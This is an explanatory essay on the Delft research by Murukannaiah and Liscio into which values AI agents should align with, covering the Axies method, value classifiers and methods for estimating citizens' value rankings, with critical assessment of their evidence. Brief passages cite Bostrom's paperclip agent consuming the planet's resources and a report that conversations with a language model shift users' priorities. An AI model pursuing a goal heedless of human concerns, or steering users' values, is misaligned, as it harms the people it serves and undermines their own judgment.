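# Pradeep Murukannaiah on which values AI agents should align with

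## The question and the argument for context-specific values

Value alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence (AI) systems to act according to human values. Pradeep Murukannaiah, a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands, has worked with colleagues on an early part of this problem, deciding which values an AI agent should learn and follow. An agent here is a program that acts with some independence, on behalf of people or among them. The group argues that an agent should align with values defined for the situation it acts in, and with the priorities that the people affected give those values, rather than rely on one general list.

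Murukannaiah is an associate professor in TU Delft's Interactive Intelligence group. He says he aims to support public dialogue and decisions on complex issues such as climate change. His approach is hybrid intelligence, in which people and AI each do the part of a task they do better. Throughout his research, he uses the concepts of values and norms, which are the expectations that members of a society have of one another's conduct. His position on values comes from joint papers, most with Enrico Liscio as first author. The fullest statement is Liscio's 2024 dissertation, *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence*, which Murukannaiah co-supervised.

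### Values, general and context-specific

A value is an abstract motivation, such as freedom or safety, that guides and justifies what people do. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) uses the term value preferences for the relative importance a person gives to different values. A person's value system is a set of values together with that person's ranking of them. Stakeholders are the people affected by a decision or an agent's conduct, and *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) includes those affected indirectly. The setting is a sociotechnical system, a society in which people, organisations and artificial agents interact under shared norms.

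Psychologists and ethicists have proposed several lists of general values, meant to apply across cultures and situations. The best known is the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with conflicting values on opposite sides. For example, universalism (concern for the well-being of others) is opposite achievement (the pursuit of one's own success). McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers on value alignment in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and found that most of those they examined take their idea of values from Schwartz. They attribute this to the theory's empirical support and to its structure, which is easy to program.

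The Delft group defines a context-specific value as one that is applicable to a context and defined within it. Privacy, their example, is applicable when people share information on social media, whereas physical health probably is not. Its meaning also depends on context. Privacy can mean several things, including freedom from intrusion, but on social media the group defines it as a person's ability to control how others collect, process and spread information about them.

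The group expects context-specific values to be more useful in practice. In a decision about green energy, an agent could ask people to choose between security and self-direction, or between landscape preservation and energy independence. The group conjectures that laypeople would find the second choice easier and that policy makers would learn more from it.

Much of their data comes from Participatory Value Evaluation (PVE), a form of online consultation. As Liscio describes it, a PVE gives citizens a fixed set of policy options and information about their effects. Participants choose among the options under a constraint, such as a limited number of points to distribute, and may add a written reason for each choice, called a motivation. In spring 2020 one PVE asked people in the Netherlands which COVID-19 restrictions the government should lift, and another asked residents of the municipality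 of Súdwest-Fryslân about energy policy. One participant who wanted nursing homes to admit visitors again wrote a motivation expressing a concern that the choice alone would not have revealed: "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona."

### The argument

The case for context-specific values rests on five premises, spread over the group's papers:

1. An agent that acts for people has to know their values.
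2. Not every general value is relevant in every context.
3. People rank values differently across contexts. Someone may put freedom above safety in general, and safety above freedom in a pandemic.
4. Questionnaires about values in the abstract produce hypothetical answers.
5. A fixed value system, loaded into agents in advance, would reflect only a few, powerful people.

From these the group concludes that an agent should find out, in each context, which values matter there and how the stakeholders rank them.

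Liscio supports the need to know people's values with a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligent agent told to make paperclips uses up the planet's resources because it takes account of nothing else that people care about. The point about relevance is also easy to accept, but on its own it justifies only dropping the items on Schwartz's list that have no bearing on energy policy and keeping the rest as they are. Liscio calls general and context-specific values complementary. General values help explain behaviour across contexts, while context-specific ones serve concrete tasks such as designing a chicken husbandry system. The argument for context-specific values therefore depends mostly on the claim that people's priorities change with context.

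### Shifting weights or shifting meanings

Recent evidence suggests that people's priorities shift with context. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in a Schwartz questionnaire. They also chose concrete questions they considered important and distinctive for their culture, ranked the values that bore on each one, and wrote an answer. A language model then translated those values into Schwartz's ten so that the two rankings could be compared. A person's questionnaire ranking agreed with their ranking for a specific question on about 53% of value pairs, against 50% for random ordering. Average priorities also differed by topic. Conformity outweighed self-direction in questions about law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153), while the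 reverse held in questions about personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361).

These results fit the group's premise, with two cautions. Any mistakes the language model made in translating values would tend to move the 53% towards chance, so the true link between general and situated priorities may be stronger. The topic averages pool different people answering different questions, so they do not show any one person reversing a ranking.

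People's values may also stay the same while the way they express them changes. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) takes this view and cites a review of 25 experiments in which researchers shifted people's reported priorities by small to medium amounts. It also reports that talking with a large language model temporarily shifts people's priorities towards personal concerns. If so, an agent that followed every change in priorities might be following a temporary influence, possibly from the agent itself.

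Even if rankings do change with context, the values themselves might not. Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, propose a design on exactly this basis. A society agrees on what each value means, in the form of a function that scores every option for how well it serves that value. Each person then has a set of weights, one per value, and the weights depend on the context. For person *j* in context *c*, the score of an option *e* is the weighted sum

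*A*ⱼ(*c*, *e*) = *w*₁(*c*) · *A*₁(*e*) + … + *w*ₘ(*c*) · *A*ₘ(*e*),

where *A*₁ to *A*ₘ are the shared scoring functions for the *m* values and *w*₁ to *w*ₘ are the person's weights in that context. Only the weights have to be learned again when the context changes.

A later paper from the same Madrid group, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a driver choosing between a short route through a congested city centre and a longer highway route. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2, where scores nearer zero are better. A driver who counts efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability gets totals of −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the highway, and takes the highway. If the same driver counted efficiency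 four times as heavily on a business trip, the totals would be −9.2 and −9.6, and the driver would take the city route. The driver's priorities would have changed with the context, but the meaning of "efficiency" would not.

The example of freedom and safety in a pandemic fits this design as well as it fits the Delft group's. So do the findings of Yao and colleagues. They measured every shift on Schwartz's ten fixed dimensions, so they could not have detected a change in what a value means. Shifting priorities are a reason to learn weights for each context, but not yet a reason to redefine the values.

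Cases like privacy, where the meaning of the value itself varies, give better support for context-specific definitions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues concede that people need not understand a value in the same way. Their example is fairness, which can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of the workload. They still assume that people agree on what a value means, partly because this makes value systems easier to compare, and they note that some fields, such as medicine, have come close to such agreement. Their tests ran in simulations built on that assumption, so the tests don't show how often real people agree.

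The two designs are also closer than they first appear. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues start from a list of values already identified as relevant to the domain and fix each value's meaning there. That is close to what the Delft group asks for. The two groups still disagree about how widely a meaning can be shared before it stops fitting. Axies, the Delft group's method for finding the values of a context, cannot reason about value preferences, as the 2025 paper objects, but the group leaves that task to a separate step.

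### Who draws the boundary of a context

The argument for context-specific values assumes that someone can say where one context ends and the next begins. The Delft group leaves this open, because Axies starts from a context its users have already defined, and the group acknowledges that defining one is a significant challenge. In the group's example, the COVID-19 consultation collected residents' opinions, and the resulting values might not suit healthcare providers, whom the group treats as a different context. On this view, a context includes the people consulted as well as the subject, so whoever commissions a PVE and decides whom to invite partly determines which values result.

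Other researchers have not solved the problem either. McKinlay and colleagues say that a general structure for contexts is very difficult to define, and that a context can change from one decision to the next. For example, a social care robot may need to act on different values with a patient, a professional and a relative. Contexts can also become too narrow. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that if a system includes the time of day in the context, it might give a person different priorities at 9:00 and at 9:01. They suggest limiting the number of contexts that can trigger a change.

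Stakeholders could help define the contexts. Participants in the study by Yao and colleagues chose which situations revealed their culture's values, and their choices differed somewhat: Singaporeans picked questions on religion about two percentage points more often than the average across the four cultures. But participants chose from a pool that the researchers had assembled and filtered with a language model, within a fixed set of 15 topics. Liscio leaves detecting context shifts to future work and suggests that an agent could ask people which circumstances would change their priorities.

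### What questionnaires can and cannot show

Liscio and colleagues argue that asking people directly about their value preferences often yields incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not reflect real-life behaviour. The weak link that Yao and colleagues found between questionnaires and concrete situations is consistent with this. *AI and My Values* (2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with it. Participants compared a chart of their values from a Schwartz survey with one that a language model had inferred from their casual conversations, without knowing which was which. Three quarters of them judged the survey chart the better representation. However, they were judging how well each chart represented their values overall, and a chart that does this well can still be a poor guide to a particular decision.

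A PVE is also a survey, and its participants do not have to live by the options they pick, so the premise should not be read as an objection to surveys in general. The advantage of a PVE is that participants face a concrete decision with constraints and are invited to give their reasons. The reasons matter because choices alone are ambiguous. Yao and colleagues describe two participants who both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The one from Singapore stressed accurate and verifiable information, and the one from China stressed public safety and social order.

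### Whose values, and why follow them

The claim about powerful people is partly political. Liscio argues that a preloaded value system would likely reflect only a small subset of individuals. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* argues that people value conflicting things, so there are effectively no preferences that all of humanity shares, which is a reason to doubt that any neutral value system exists.

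This is a good argument against letting a few people fix the priorities for everyone, but it gives less support to context-specific values. A broad, representative group could write a general list, and a few specialists could write a context-specific one. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility in their own work, where a small group of experts identified the values and stakeholders took part only passively, through opinions they had already given.

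There is also a safety argument for fixing values in advance. McKinlay and colleagues argue that an agent which takes all its values from its stakeholders in effect has only one value, satisfying them, which makes it flexible but unpredictable. They think it is safer to build in clear, well-defined values, along with methods for interpreting them in context, because people can then predict and audit what the agent does. The Delft group would have to show that its approach makes agents comparably easy to predict and audit.

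A more basic problem is that the project describes what people value, which does not establish that an agent ought to act on those values, even if it infers everyone's correctly. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies David Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought" to methods that learn from human choices. A person's choice may express a deep commitment, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding, and more data of the same kind cannot settle what the person should have chosen. Written motivations can help to tell a commitment from a misunderstanding, but they cannot show that the commitment is a good one.

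Liscio accepts this limit. He places the work within descriptive ethics, the study of how people reason about values, and warns that deriving moral rules from such data implicitly treats the average view as correct. He proposes that AI systems take no moral stance and instead give people the contextual information they need to make normative decisions themselves. This position is coherent for an agent that supports policy makers, but it is harder to apply to an agent that has to act on its own. In that case, someone must add a further premise, such as that people affected by a decision are entitled to have their values count in it.

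### Value inference as a sequence of steps

The group calls the practical task of working out which values matter in a context, and how stakeholders rank them, "value inference". They have divided it into steps in two ways.

In the 2023 paper, Liscio and colleagues name identification, estimation and aggregation. Identification finds the values relevant to the context. Estimation uses each person's actions, and the reasons given for them, to work out how that person ranks those values. Aggregation combines the individual value systems into one or several for the group. In the 2024 dissertation, Liscio names identification, classification and estimation. Classification detects which values a piece of text expresses and supplies part of the evidence for estimation.

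Each version leaves out a step that the other includes. The 2023 version treats classification as a tool within estimation rather than a separate step, so a misread sentence and a badly calculated ranking look like the same kind of error. The 2024 version ends with one person's value system and leaves aggregation to a later chapter, "Beyond Value Inference", so a government could not use the sequence alone to decide what to do when citizens disagree.

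Both texts illustrate the process with an imaginary stakeholder called Amber, who takes part in an online deliberation about COVID-19 rules, but they differ in what her agent checks. In the 2023 version, the agent checks whether the list of values is incomplete, whether it has misinterpreted her behaviour, and whether she disputes that her value system differs from society's. The 2024 version drops the comparison with society, and the agent checks separately whether it has misread her written reasons and whether it has her ranking wrong.

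Both versions need Amber to help with the checking. People are often unaware of their own value preferences, so the group does not expect an algorithm to recover them from behaviour alone, and wants agents to prompt reflection and discussion along the way. Both versions also take the record of what people did and wrote as given, and neither covers how a designer would turn the inferred values into rules for an agent's conduct.

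## Finding the values of a context: the Axies method and its test

Axies, the Delft group's method for identifying values, is named after the Greek word for values. A few people read opinions on a topic and write down the values behind them, while software chooses what they read next (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021). The input is a collection of opinions from one context, such as the motivations that participants write in a PVE. The output is a list of values, each with a name, some keywords and a "defining goal", which is what a person who holds the value wants in that context.

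The group gives two reasons for leaving the judgments to people. The first is that values are abstractions, and the group holds that only human intelligence can form such concepts and decide whether they are relevant. People find this hard too, so the method gives them the smaller task of working out what lies behind one opinion at a time. The second is that humans ought to be the ones who judge what is relevant, as Liscio writes. Better language models weaken the first reason but not the second.

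### How the software chooses what people read

The Dutch consultation on COVID-19 restrictions produced 59,461 usable opinions, far more than anyone would read. Axies therefore tries to show each reader a small but varied sample. It first turns every opinion into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, using Sentence-BERT, a language model from 2019 that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Each value that a reader writes down also gets a vector. If *M*(*x*) is the vector of a text *x*, a value *v* with name *n* and keywords *k*₁ to *k*ₘ has the vector

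*M*(*v*) = [*M*(*n*) + *M*(*k*₁) + … + *M*(*k*ₘ)] / ‖*M*(*n*) + *M*(*k*₁) + … + *M*(*k*ₘ)‖.

The division scales the sum to length 1. The software can then compare any opinion with any value by cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them.

The rule for picking the next opinion is farthest-first traversal. For each unread opinion *o*, the software stores a number *d*(*o*), the distance to the nearest thing already covered. "Covered" means the opinions that anyone in the group has seen and the values that this reader has written down. The reader gets the opinion with the largest *d*(*o*). After the reader has responded, the software updates the rest:

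*d*(*o*) ← the smallest of the old *d*(*o*), the distance from *o* to the opinion just shown, and the distance from *o* to each value just added or changed.

Suppose two unread opinions have distances of 0.6 and 0.5. The reader sees the first, about lonely nursing-home residents, and adds the value "mental health". If the second opinion is also about loneliness and is 0.1 from the new value, its distance drops to 0.1 and it moves to the back of the queue.

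This rule favours unusual opinions, which should help readers find concerns that few participants raised. But the finished list does not show how common a value is, and a garbled or badly translated opinion may come up early because it resembles nothing else.

### From opinions to a list

Readers, called annotators, first work alone. For each opinion, they can add a value or revise an earlier one, and the value's name doesn't have to appear in the text. The software suggests five related keywords for each new name. Annotators stop when several new opinions in a row have led to no changes in their list, and a chart of their recent actions helps them judge this. They can also bring up opinions close to a value they want to refine.

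The annotators then pool their lists and discuss the values in pairs, starting with the two most similar because those are the most likely to be merged. Whoever wrote a value explains it, and the group merges the pair, rewords one or both, or leaves both unchanged. Finally, they write the defining goals and check the list against five of the six features that Schwartz ascribes to values. They skip the sixth, which is that values transcend contexts.

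To test the method, the researchers recruited four graduate students and two postdoctoral researchers, all working on topics related to values, and split them into two groups of three. Each group drew up one list of values from the COVID-19 opinions and another from 3,221 opinions on energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, all machine-translated from Dutch into English. Individual results differed a good deal; in the second group, one annotator found 6 energy values and another found 19. Merging reduced the pooled lists from 32–40 values each to 9–14. Each list took roughly nine person-hours of recorded time, which is little for a public consultation.

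The lists mix familiar values with very local ones:

| Context and group | Value | Defining goal, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, group 1 | Economic prosperity | Being able to afford what you need |
| COVID-19, group 1 | Fairness | Measures apply to everyone, whatever their age or region |
| COVID-19, group 2 | Mental health | Protecting and improving emotional well-being |
| Energy, group 1 | Landscape preservation | Leaving the landscape untouched |
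| Energy, group 1 | Energy independence | Having a source of energy without external providers |
| Energy, group 2 | Fairness | Dividing benefits and responsibilities properly |
| Energy, group 2 | Inevitability | Accepting that action is needed even against one's preferences |

The two definitions of fairness bear on whether values change in meaning between contexts or only in weight. Fairness meant the same rules for everyone in the COVID-19 context and sharing out burdens and benefits in the energy context. Different groups wrote the two definitions, but each group made the same distinction within its own lists. The first group's energy list has "distributional justice", a fair distribution of burdens and benefits, and the second group's COVID-19 list has "equality", the same treatment for all. This supports context-specific definitions, although the annotators were values researchers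 who had instructions to define each value for its context.

Other entries are doubtful as values. "Inevitability" and "acceptance of misbehavior" are closer to beliefs about the situation than to motivations. The second group used "acceptance of misbehavior" to mean accepting that some people will not follow the COVID-19 rules. An agent could ask people how strongly they hold such beliefs, but it is less clear what aligning with them would mean.

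### Are the lists useful for policy?

The 2021 paper tested only the group's own lists. The researchers then repeated the test with Schwartz's ten general values added, and Liscio reports this larger version in his dissertation. The raters were two graduate students with a background in technology and policy making, whom the group calls policy experts. For every value in both contexts, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that knowing citizens' preferences about it would help them make policy. The values appeared in random order, without the names of their lists. Agreement between the raters, on a measure where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.68 to 0.74 after they discussed their differences and rated again, but stayed at 0.51 for Schwartz's values.

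The raters found the lists most useful in the contexts they were made for. Liscio reports the size of each difference as Cliff's delta, which is calculated by pairing every value on one list with every value on the other. It is the share of pairs in which the first list's value scored higher, minus the share in which it scored lower. For energy policy, the energy values scored higher than Schwartz's, with a delta of 0.92 out of a maximum of 1. For COVID-19, the COVID-19 values scored higher than Schwartz's, with a delta of 0.66. Both count as large effects. Liscio suggests that the gap was smaller for COVID-19 because the pandemic affected so many parts of life that general values remained informative, which would mean that tailored lists help most in narrow contexts.

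A list made for a different context had no such advantage. The COVID-19 values did about as well as Schwartz's for energy policy (0.07), and the energy values did worse than Schwartz's for COVID-19 (−0.47, not statistically significant). A designer who is unsure of a context's boundaries may therefore be safer with Schwartz's general list.

There were only two raters, and their scores for individual values were unstable. The same two people had rated the group's lists for the 2021 paper, where "care" and "representation" scored below 3 in their own contexts. In the later ratings, the low-scoring values were "control", "representation", "technological innovation" and "equal opportunities". The overall contrast between contexts appeared both times, but the scores are too unstable to justify dropping any value from a list. The raters were also asked only whether information would be useful,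 which allowed a belief such as "inevitability" to score above 3, even for COVID-19.

### Can laypeople understand and apply them?

For the remaining questions, the researchers hired crowd workers online. Of the 115 who finished, 72 passed the attention checks. Each worker rated how clear the values on one list were and how easy it was to tell pairs of them apart, then marked which of those values, if any, lay behind each of a set of opinions. For each list, the researchers used 100 opinions from its context and had three workers mark each opinion.

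| List | Number of values | Mean clarity (1 to 5) | Annotations on 100 opinions | Mean agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, group 1 | 11 | 4.47 | 238 | 0.13 |
| COVID-19, group 2 | 9 | 4.34 | 172 | 0.25 |
| Schwartz, COVID-19 opinions | 10 | 4.58 (both contexts) | 113 | 0.06 |
| Energy, group 1 | 14 | 3.95 | 149 | 0.16 |
| Energy, group 2 | 13 | 4.29 | 183 | 0.23 |
| Schwartz, energy opinions | 10 | 4.58 (both contexts) | 90 | 0.10 |

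Schwartz's values were significantly clearer than the energy values, with a large effect, and about as clear as the COVID-19 values. Liscio attributes this to Schwartz's list having been refined for years and to energy policy being a specialised subject. The least clear value was "distrust", whose defining goal is that governments and large companies should not solve problems for citizens. Workers could tell values apart about equally well on all the lists.

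The raters' scores support half of the group's original conjecture, that context-specific values are more informative to policy makers than general ones. The other half, that laypeople would find context-specific values easier to choose between, remains open. No experiment had laypeople choose between two such values, and the clarity ratings give some reason to doubt that they would find it easier.

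The results were better when workers applied the values to opinions. They used the context-specific values more often than Schwartz's. List length does not explain the difference, since the nine values of the second COVID-19 list drew more annotations than Schwartz's ten. Workers also agreed with one another more when using the context-specific values. The agreement column shows the average Fleiss' kappa across individual values, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The advantage was statistically significant in both contexts, but agreement was low for every list.

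Agreement was highest for values with a concrete subject, at 0.63 for both "economic security" and "landscape preservation" and 0.51 for "mental health". Abstract values often had low agreement, even with a definition written for the context. "Autonomy" scored −0.07 on one COVID-19 list and 0.01 on the other, although "freedom" reached 0.34 on an energy list. Part of the gain may come from naming things that people openly write about, such as jobs or the view, rather than from defining general values more precisely.

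The comparison also favoured the new lists because the 100 test opinions came from the same collections that the annotators had used to build those lists. Opinions on the same subject from another source, such as healthcare workers, would have been a harder test.

### Do two groups find the same values?

The researchers judged the consistency of the two groups' lists by how much their values overlapped. They counted an opinion as expressing a value if at least two of the three workers who labeled the opinion had marked that value. For each pair of values, one from each list, they divided the number of opinions expressing both by the number expressing at least one. Every value had some overlap with at least one value on the other group's list for the same context. "Economic prosperity" matched "economic security", and "planning for rainy days" matched "technical reliability". The second group's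 "fairness" in energy overlapped with both "equal opportunities" and "regional benefits" on the first group's list.

Liscio, Jonker and Murukannaiah (2022) go too far when they conclude, in *Identifying Context-Specific Values via Hybrid Intelligence*, that Axies gives consistent lists whoever applies it. A single shared opinion is enough for some overlap, and Liscio acknowledges that the comparison was qualitative and needs a better experiment. The annotators and the two policy raters were also all highly educated, between 20 and 35 years old and living in the Netherlands. Two groups of such people can agree and still miss what people of other ages and backgrounds would have seen in the same opinions.

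The same overlap measure showed only weak links between the new values and Schwartz's. In the energy context, a few general values, such as self-direction and universalism, each corresponded to several specific ones, while stimulation and tradition corresponded to almost none. This fits the premise that only some general values matter in a given context. The comparison used only Schwartz's list of general values, so another list might have fitted better.

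### What newer language models change

Liscio and colleagues note that Axies was never compared with a version without its AI parts, so nobody knows whether farthest-first traversal finds more values than reading opinions at random. The question matters less than it did in 2021, because a current language model can read all 59,461 opinions, which removes the main reason for sampling them.

Language models have also become good at recognising values in text. *EAVIT* (2025) reports that they outperform earlier methods. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two models jointly chose the most prominent of Schwartz's ten values in each of 1,000 short Russian texts. At least one of two human annotators independently chose the same value for 95.0% of the texts, and both did for 61.1%. The two humans agreed on 62.4%, so much of the remaining disagreement reflects the difficulty of the task itself.

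Human annotators in that study reached a kappa of 0.58 with Schwartz's values, whereas the Delft crowd workers agreed barely more than chance would predict. The later annotators had a reference guide and had to pick exactly one value per text, while the Delft workers could mark several or none. Still, the gap suggests that the poor agreement on Schwartz's list in the Delft test was partly due to the task and the opinions being annotated, and not only to the list being general.

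Recognising ten given values is different from deciding which values belong on a context's list, but some researchers now automate a version of the second task too. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) describes how they group social media posts or conversations with AI by the similarity of their vectors, then name the resulting clusters. The paper also cites a warning that such methods can reproduce cultural and social biases from the models' training data, and so need checks on validity and stability.

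People affected by the decision could supply some of those checks. They had only a passive role in the Delft test. Liscio and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a comprehensive list needs a representative set of stakeholders to be actively involved, and needs updating over time. Liscio suggests asking stakeholders whether a list covers all their preferences, and having them compare how they interpret its values. A language model could draft the list in minutes, leaving more of the nine person-hours for that discussion.

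## Detecting values in text and estimating a person's priorities

Once a context has its list of values, an agent still has to work out how each person ranks them. Much of the evidence in the Delft group's approach is text, so software first has to classify the values in it. The group's main experiments on value classification, in 2022 and 2023, used BERT, a 2018 language model that needs training on labelled examples.

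### Recognising values across contexts

The same word can express different values in different contexts. Liscio points out that "taxes" may suggest authority in a libertarian blog and community in a socialist one. To measure the effect, he and his colleagues used about 35,000 tweets from seven contexts, including Black Lives Matter, All Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests and Hurricane Sandy. Human annotators had labeled each tweet as nonmoral or as expressing one or more of ten general moral values, such as fairness or betrayal.

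The researchers scored classifiers by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a classifier misses values or reports ones that are absent. Classifiers trained on six contexts averaged 64.8 on the seventh, compared with 46.0 for labeling every tweet nonmoral. Further training on the seventh context raised the average to 74.2, and a small sample of its tweets was enough for most of the gain. But this training also lowered the classifiers' average on the original six contexts from 73.4 to 66.2.

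In 2023 the group introduced Tomea, a method for comparing what classifiers have learned. Tomea estimates how much each word pushes a classifier towards a value, then adds up these effects over all the tweets from a context. This produces a list of influential words for each value, which researchers can compare across contexts. The more two contexts differed on this measure, the worse a classifier trained on one performed on the other (a correlation of −0.79). Crowd workers also judged which word lists were similar, and their judgments agreed only moderately with Tomea's results (a correlation of 0.4).

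Some of the differences matter politically. "Equality" was a strong sign of fairness in both the Black Lives Matter and the All Lives Matter tweets. But for subversion, the influential words included "encourage" and "defiance" in the Black Lives Matter tweets, and "overthrow" and "mayhem" in the All Lives Matter tweets. A classifier trained to detect subversion in one movement's tweets could easily misclassify the other's.

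Liscio concludes that errors across contexts are infrequent but can be critical. "Infrequent" is too favorable, because in two of the seven contexts, a classifier trained on other contexts scored lower than labeling everything nonmoral would have. However, in about 60% of the classifier's errors on unfamiliar contexts, at least one human annotator had chosen the same label, so many of these errors were defensible readings.

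Newer language models can classify values without special training, and the study of Russian texts described earlier suggests that they can do it well. The motivations in the Delft energy survey have proved harder to classify. In *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) gave 50 of them to a small open model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and asked it to predict which of 20 values each of five annotators would see in them. The model's average F1 was 0.217 on a scale from 0 to 1, rising to about 0.35 when the prompt also showed how that annotator had labelled the same text and nine similar ones for sentiment, emotion, argument and topic.

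The five annotators barely agreed on the values (kappa of 0.0144), so no single set of labels could have matched the judgments of all five. A stronger model would probably do better than this one, but it could not remove the disagreement, and the best person to ask what a motivation meant is the person who wrote it.

### Why written reasons outrank choices

In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) compared five methods for estimating a person's ranking of values from their choices and motivations. These can conflict, as when someone supports a solar subsidy that most people link to sustainability but mentions only the money it saves. In such cases the group gives priority to the motivation.

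The group justifies its approach with the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing is "deliberatively consequential", meaning that to value something is partly to treat it as a reason when deciding what to do. For example, someone who values online privacy will consider privacy before posting a photo of colleagues. The group infers that if people choose by deliberating about their values, those values should show up in the reasons they give.

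The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral choices come from intuition rather than reasoning. If he is right, a written reason may be an afterthought. The group replies that it is studying valuing as a deliberative process, to support public participation, and is not modelling moral decisions in general. That aim is reasonable for a consultation, but it does not show that any particular participant deliberated.

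The methods can also lower a value's rank because a participant left it out of a short comment, which Scheffler's claim does not justify. The participant may have thought the value too obvious to mention.

### From points to a ranking

In the energy survey, participants divided 100 points among six policy options. The group relates these points to values through a value-option matrix, *VO*, with a row for each value and a column for each option. An entry is 1 if the value is relevant to the option and 0 otherwise. Every participant starts with the same matrix, in which a value counts as relevant to an option if at least 20 motivations for that option expressed it.

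If *C* is the list of points a person gave to the options, the scores of the values are

*U* = *VO* × *C*.

In other words, each value collects the points from every option that has a 1 in its row. The paper's example is a participant who gives the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points:

| Value | 1. Municipality leads | 2. Residents do it themselves | 3. Market decides | 4. A few large sites | 5. Storage | 6. Major supplier | Score |
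|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *v*₁ Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| *v*₂ Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| *v*₃ Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| *v*₄ Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| *v*₅ Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| Points given | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 20 | |

Method C, which uses choices alone, ranks the values by these scores: cost-effectiveness, cooperation, nature and landscape, leadership, self-determination.

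Method MC corrects the matrix when a motivation conflicts with that ranking. Suppose the participant writes just one motivation, for option 3, and mentions only leadership. Three values rank above leadership, but the participant did not mention them, so the method treats them as irrelevant to this person's support for option 3 and sets their entries in that column to 0. Cost-effectiveness and cooperation each lose 30 points, while nature and landscape loses none because its entry was already 0. The scores become 70, 70, 60, 50 and 30, and leadership rises from fourth place to third.

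The method can only take points away. For example, if a participant supports storage for the sake of cooperation, which has a 0 in the storage column, cost-effectiveness loses its points there but cooperation gains none. The paper's text applies the correction only to values that the participant never mentions, but its pseudocode omits this condition, so an implementation that follows the pseudocode could remove points from a value named in the same motivation.

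The other three methods are simpler to describe:

- Method M ignores the points and ranks values by how often the person's motivations mention them.
- Method TB uses motivations only to break ties, placing a value that the person mentions above one that they do not.
- Method MO compares motivations across options, so if someone supports option 1 for leadership and option 2 for self-determination, it removes self-determination from option 1 and leadership from option 2.

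The group also tested a combination that applies MO, then MC, then TB.

### Testing the methods on the energy survey

Of the survey's 1,376 participants, 876 wrote at least one motivation, for a total of 3,229. Annotators had identified 18 values in these texts, and the group kept the five most frequent. Two evaluators who knew the survey then read participants' points and motivations. For each pair of values, they chose the one that mattered more to the participant, rated the two as equal, or answered that they could not tell.

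The two evaluators gave the same answer to 122 of the 269 comparisons they both answered (kappa 0.247). On those 122, the combined method matched their answer 2.64 times as often as the method that uses only choices. Method M, which uses only motivations, did about as well, so most of the gain came from using motivations, and the corrections to the matrix added little. Liscio's dissertation presents the combination as better than either source alone, whereas the journal paper describes its advantage over motivations alone as slight and recommends tests on other data.

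The figure of 2.64 also makes the new methods look better than they are, because the matrix put method C at a disadvantage. Cost-effectiveness has a 1 in every column, so it gets all 100 points and ranks first, or joint first, for every participant. Options 1 and 2 have a 1 for every value, so points given to them raise all five scores equally and can't show which values a participant prioritizes. On average, those two options received more than half of the points.

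A matrix with graded entries would have tested choices more fairly. For option 1, annotators found leadership in 349 motivations and self-determination in 35, but the matrix treats the two values as equally relevant. The evaluators also judged only values that the methods ranked differently, so the ratio is weak evidence of how similar the complete rankings were.

The choice of method could still change the advice a government receives. Averaged over participants, leadership ranked first when the group used motivations alone, and last or nearly last when it used choices alone. Neither result is clearly right. About three quarters of mentions of leadership came from motivations for option 1, whose description began "The municipality takes the lead", so some participants may have been echoing the wording.

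For the 500 people who wrote no motivations, the combined method gives the same ranking as method C, with cost-effectiveness at the top. A government that used the combined method would therefore be mixing rankings based on people's reasons with rankings that largely reflect how the researchers set up the matrix.

Above all, no participant confirmed a ranking. Annotators decided which values the motivations expressed, and evaluators decided what the participants cared about most. The test shows that the better methods interpret the evidence somewhat as two informed readers do, but not that the rankings are correct. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge this and say the most effective remedy would be to consult the participants.

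### Asking the participants

The group illustrates such a consultation with an imaginary stakeholder, Amber. Her agent has estimated her value system from her votes and arguments in the online deliberation. In the 2023 version, by Liscio and colleagues, the agent asks her specific questions, such as why she upvoted a particular proposal. It can also show her which values it found in her arguments. She might correct its reading or realise that she had not thought the matter through.

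The group wants such exchanges throughout the process, because people can often express their values only in concrete situations and some values emerge only in discussion. Amber and her agent may also talk to other participants and find that the list of values needs changing, or that the language model misreads a minority language. The group insists that such changes not be fully automatic. Liscio adds that people should be able to tell their agents how much weight to give their written reasons compared with their choices.

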